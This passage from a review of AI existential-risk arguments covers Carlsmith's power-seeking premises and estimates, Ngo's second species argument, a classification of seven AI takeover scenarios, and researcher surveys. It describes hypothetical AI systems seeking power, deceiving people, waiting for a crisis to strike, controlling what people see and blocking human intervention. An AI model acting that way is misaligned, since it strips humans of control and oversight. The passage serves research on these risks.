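The words "in aggregate" in Carlsmith's fifth premise matter most for the shift away from single-system takeover. The premise does not require any one system to overpower its rivals and dominate the world. Many systems could satisfy it by seeking power separately, without a common plan, as long as humans ended up with none. Carlsmith pointed out that chimpanzees are powerless against humanity even though no single person or institution rules the world.

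He also did not assume that takeoff would be fast or discontinuous, that one group would get far ahead, or that AI would cause an intelligence explosion. Any of these would make the danger harder to handle, but he thought serious risks could arise without them. He thought humans would be in a weak position if nearly all the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and also drove most scientific and economic growth.

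He gave the fifth premise 40 percent because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the loss of everything. After a disaster on that scale, governments might ban certain systems, and people would have other AI systems to help them. Accidents had already led several countries to use less nuclear power than they otherwise would have. On the other hand, safer systems may cost more or do less, which would put careful people at a disadvantage. Some misaligned systems might also wait for a crisis, as in Christiano's second story.

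Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that did not fit every premise. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Fairly small changes can raise the total that much. If the probabilities of the third and fifth premises each rise from 40 to 60 percent, the total becomes nearly 12 percent. His low and high guesses for the premises produced totals between about 1 and 40 percent.

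A long chain of premises can make a conclusion look unlikely simply because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. To check for this, Carlsmith also divided the argument into three premises and again got about 5 percent, though he admitted that he was already used to thinking about the longer version. Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, got 3 percent with his own numbers and then revised it to about 4. He was slightly more optimistic than Carlsmith about people finding remedies.

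The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than in 2021, because companies compete to build capable AI agents. Someone who accepts both and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers gets a risk of about 10 percent. But Carlsmith chose those numbers assuming that researchers might have as long as 50 years to improve alignment, and they will have had far less time if such systems arrive in the 2020s.

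Carlsmith disagreed with Adamczewski, Garfinkel and Ngo about how much had changed. He thought the basic worry had stayed much the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and agents with the wrong goals might have reasons to disempower people. He saw a sudden or concentrated takeoff as one way this could happen, not as an essential part of the argument.

### Ngo's second species

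Carlsmith thought the existing analysis most like his own was Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Filan later discussed it with Ngo in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). By then Ngo thought his list of six arguments separated them too much. He saw the arguments about maximizers, about giving an AI the right goal and about ordinary methods, along with the strong version of the argument from large effects, as parts of one argument.

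He called it the *second species argument*. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and the systems will act as agents with large-scale goals. If those goals conflict with human ones, the AI systems will gain control of the future, much as humans gained control over other species. The comparison is with AI systems as a group, so it doesn't matter which of them is strongest.

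Carlsmith found this kind of comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled what happened to mice. Humans can also shape the minds they create, which chimpanzees never could. Carlsmith therefore spent much more of his report on why people would use dangerous systems and whether they could stop those systems afterwards. His premises are easier to dispute one at a time, but Ngo's argument makes it clearer what the older and newer scenarios have in common.

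### A map of takeover scenarios

By 2021 researchers had so many scenarios that they had trouble comparing them. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) classified seven. They defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most important decisions about the future.

Researchers classified the scenarios by three main variables. The first is speed, or whether capability jumps suddenly. The second is polarity, or whether one system takes over or many do. The third is whether the alignment failure is outer, as in Christiano's 2021 story, or inner, where the system acquires a goal that its training did not reward.

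| Scenario | Speed | Who takes over | Alignment failure | When people lose the ability to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Brain in a box", the classic takeover (two versions) | Fast | One system | Outer or inner | After an intelligence explosion |
| Critch's fast economy | Fast | Many systems | Outer | Once people depend on well-defended factories |
| Christiano's first story | Slow | Many systems | Outer | At no single moment |
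| Christiano's 2021 story | Slow | Many systems | Outer | When AI can control what people see and stop them from intervening |
| Critch's Production Web | Slow | Many systems | Outer | When AI can use up vital resources and people can't stop it |
| Christiano's second story | Slow | Many systems | Inner | During a war, disaster or other crisis |
| Kokotajlo's gradual takeoff with one winner | Slow | One system | Outer or inner | When one system gains a decisive strategic advantage |

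Kokotajlo's scenario shows why speed and polarity have to be separate variables. The classification also covers competition, how similar the AI systems are, and whether they cooperate or fight. But Clarke and Martin did not try to work out how cooperation or conflict would alter each scenario.

Researchers compared the slow outer alignment failures by how well the training objective captured what people wanted. In Christiano's first story, the objective includes so much human feedback that AI has to keep the world looking good in many ways. The researchers guessed that the systems might have an even chance of leaving some people alone. In the Production Web, companies train AI to maximize output, and human approval is not part of the objective. The systems then have no reason to wait until they can deceive people, and extinction is the only likely result.

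Martin, with Clarke's help, next looked at what each scenario assumes about society. Nobody has time to react if a superintelligence takes over within days, but a takeover that lasts years requires people to keep using dangerous systems after repeated failures. That would take much stronger competitive pressure or much worse decisions. Dropping the discontinuity therefore made the assumption about AI progress easier to believe but added one about how people respond to failures. Economists and political scientists can study the added assumption, but it is no less uncertain.

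The comparison also covered the power AI would need. Every scenario except Christiano's first story requires AI to be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage or some other major advantage over the rest of the world. In the slow scenarios, AI can start from a much stronger position because people have already given it factories, money or weapons.

Small disasters may help less than Garfinkel hoped. In the discussion of the classification, a co-author suggested that they could destroy trust and damage institutions, leaving people less able to handle the next failure.

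### What researchers believed in 2020

None of this work showed how many people had changed their minds. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports a survey sent in August 2020 to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organizations. Seventy-five (56 percent) replied.

They asked researchers to imagine that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and then to say how likely it was that each scenario had been responsible. The table gives the mean answers, with exact figures for the takeover scenarios that Clarke and Martin later reported:

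| Scenario | What happened | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI quickly became able to dominate the world | 16% |
| Christiano's second story | Many influence-seeking systems failed catastrophically | 16% |
| Christiano's first story | AI pursued easily measured goals, and people permanently lost some influence | 18% |
| War | Developments in AI led to a catastrophic war between humans | 15–18% |
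| Misuse | People deliberately misused AI outside such a war | 15–18% |
| Other | Anything else | 25% |

Clarke and colleagues asked people to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour, so the means need not add up to 100 percent. The medians were lower, between 10 and 12.5 percent for each named scenario and 20 percent for "other".

Respondents disagreed widely despite these similar averages. For the "Superintelligence" scenario, a quarter of the answers were 5 percent or lower and a quarter were 20 percent or higher. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more, while 64 percent of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10 percent each. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guesses) to 6 (complete certainty).

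The survey gives some support to both sides of the dispute about what had changed. Sixty-nine percent said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since they entered the field. But respondents still considered it about as likely as either of Christiano's stories, and the median researcher gave the three takeover scenarios a combined probability of 50 percent. Clarke and colleagues warned that people might have lowered their estimates because they expected another catastrophe to happen first, rather than because they had stopped believing in fast takeoff.

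The answers do not show how dangerous these researchers thought AI was. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent could divide it among the scenarios the same way as someone who put it at 50 percent. The survey also came before Critch's Production Web and Carlsmith's report, so it could not measure their influence. Most of the scenarios respondents described under "other" had never appeared in public, which suggests that Adamczewski's complaint about missing detail still applied.

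### Later surveys and reviews

Larger surveys have mostly asked how likely a catastrophe is, rather than how it would happen. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, in a survey of 550 people in 2012 to 2014, specialists in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the likelihood of catastrophe at about 20 percent, and technical researchers put it at about 7 percent. In 2016 and 2017, Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,634 experts, of whom 5 percent predicted an extremely bad outcome.

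Some participants in a later AI Impacts survey objected to this approach. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted taking part because the questions did not specify how human extinction would come about. Grace replied that it was still important to find out whether most AI researchers were worried. Her survey could measure that, but not whether they feared one system or many.

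*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) noted that researchers still lacked data on which scenarios experts found most plausible. It found that many machine learning experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least worried. People who are already worried have more reason to learn the arguments, so the correlation doesn't show that learning them makes people worry.

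Recent reviews still include the variety of arguments that Ngo noticed. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* begins with competent agents whose goals conflict with human welfare, an argument that doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a single winner. Bales and colleagues also treat power-seeking as a separate argument.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, which Amadori, Behrens and colleagues presented at a conference in 2026, divides expert opinion differently. In the "dominance doctrine", the first country or company to build superintelligence keeps control of it and gains a decisive strategic advantage. The "extinction doctrine" holds that people will lose control of superintelligence, whether to one system that suddenly turns on them or to many that gradually replace them. In the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much human work but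 leaves the basic structure of the economy and international politics in place. Bostrom's hostile AI both dominates its rivals and escapes human control, so it combines ideas that the paper assigns to separate doctrines.
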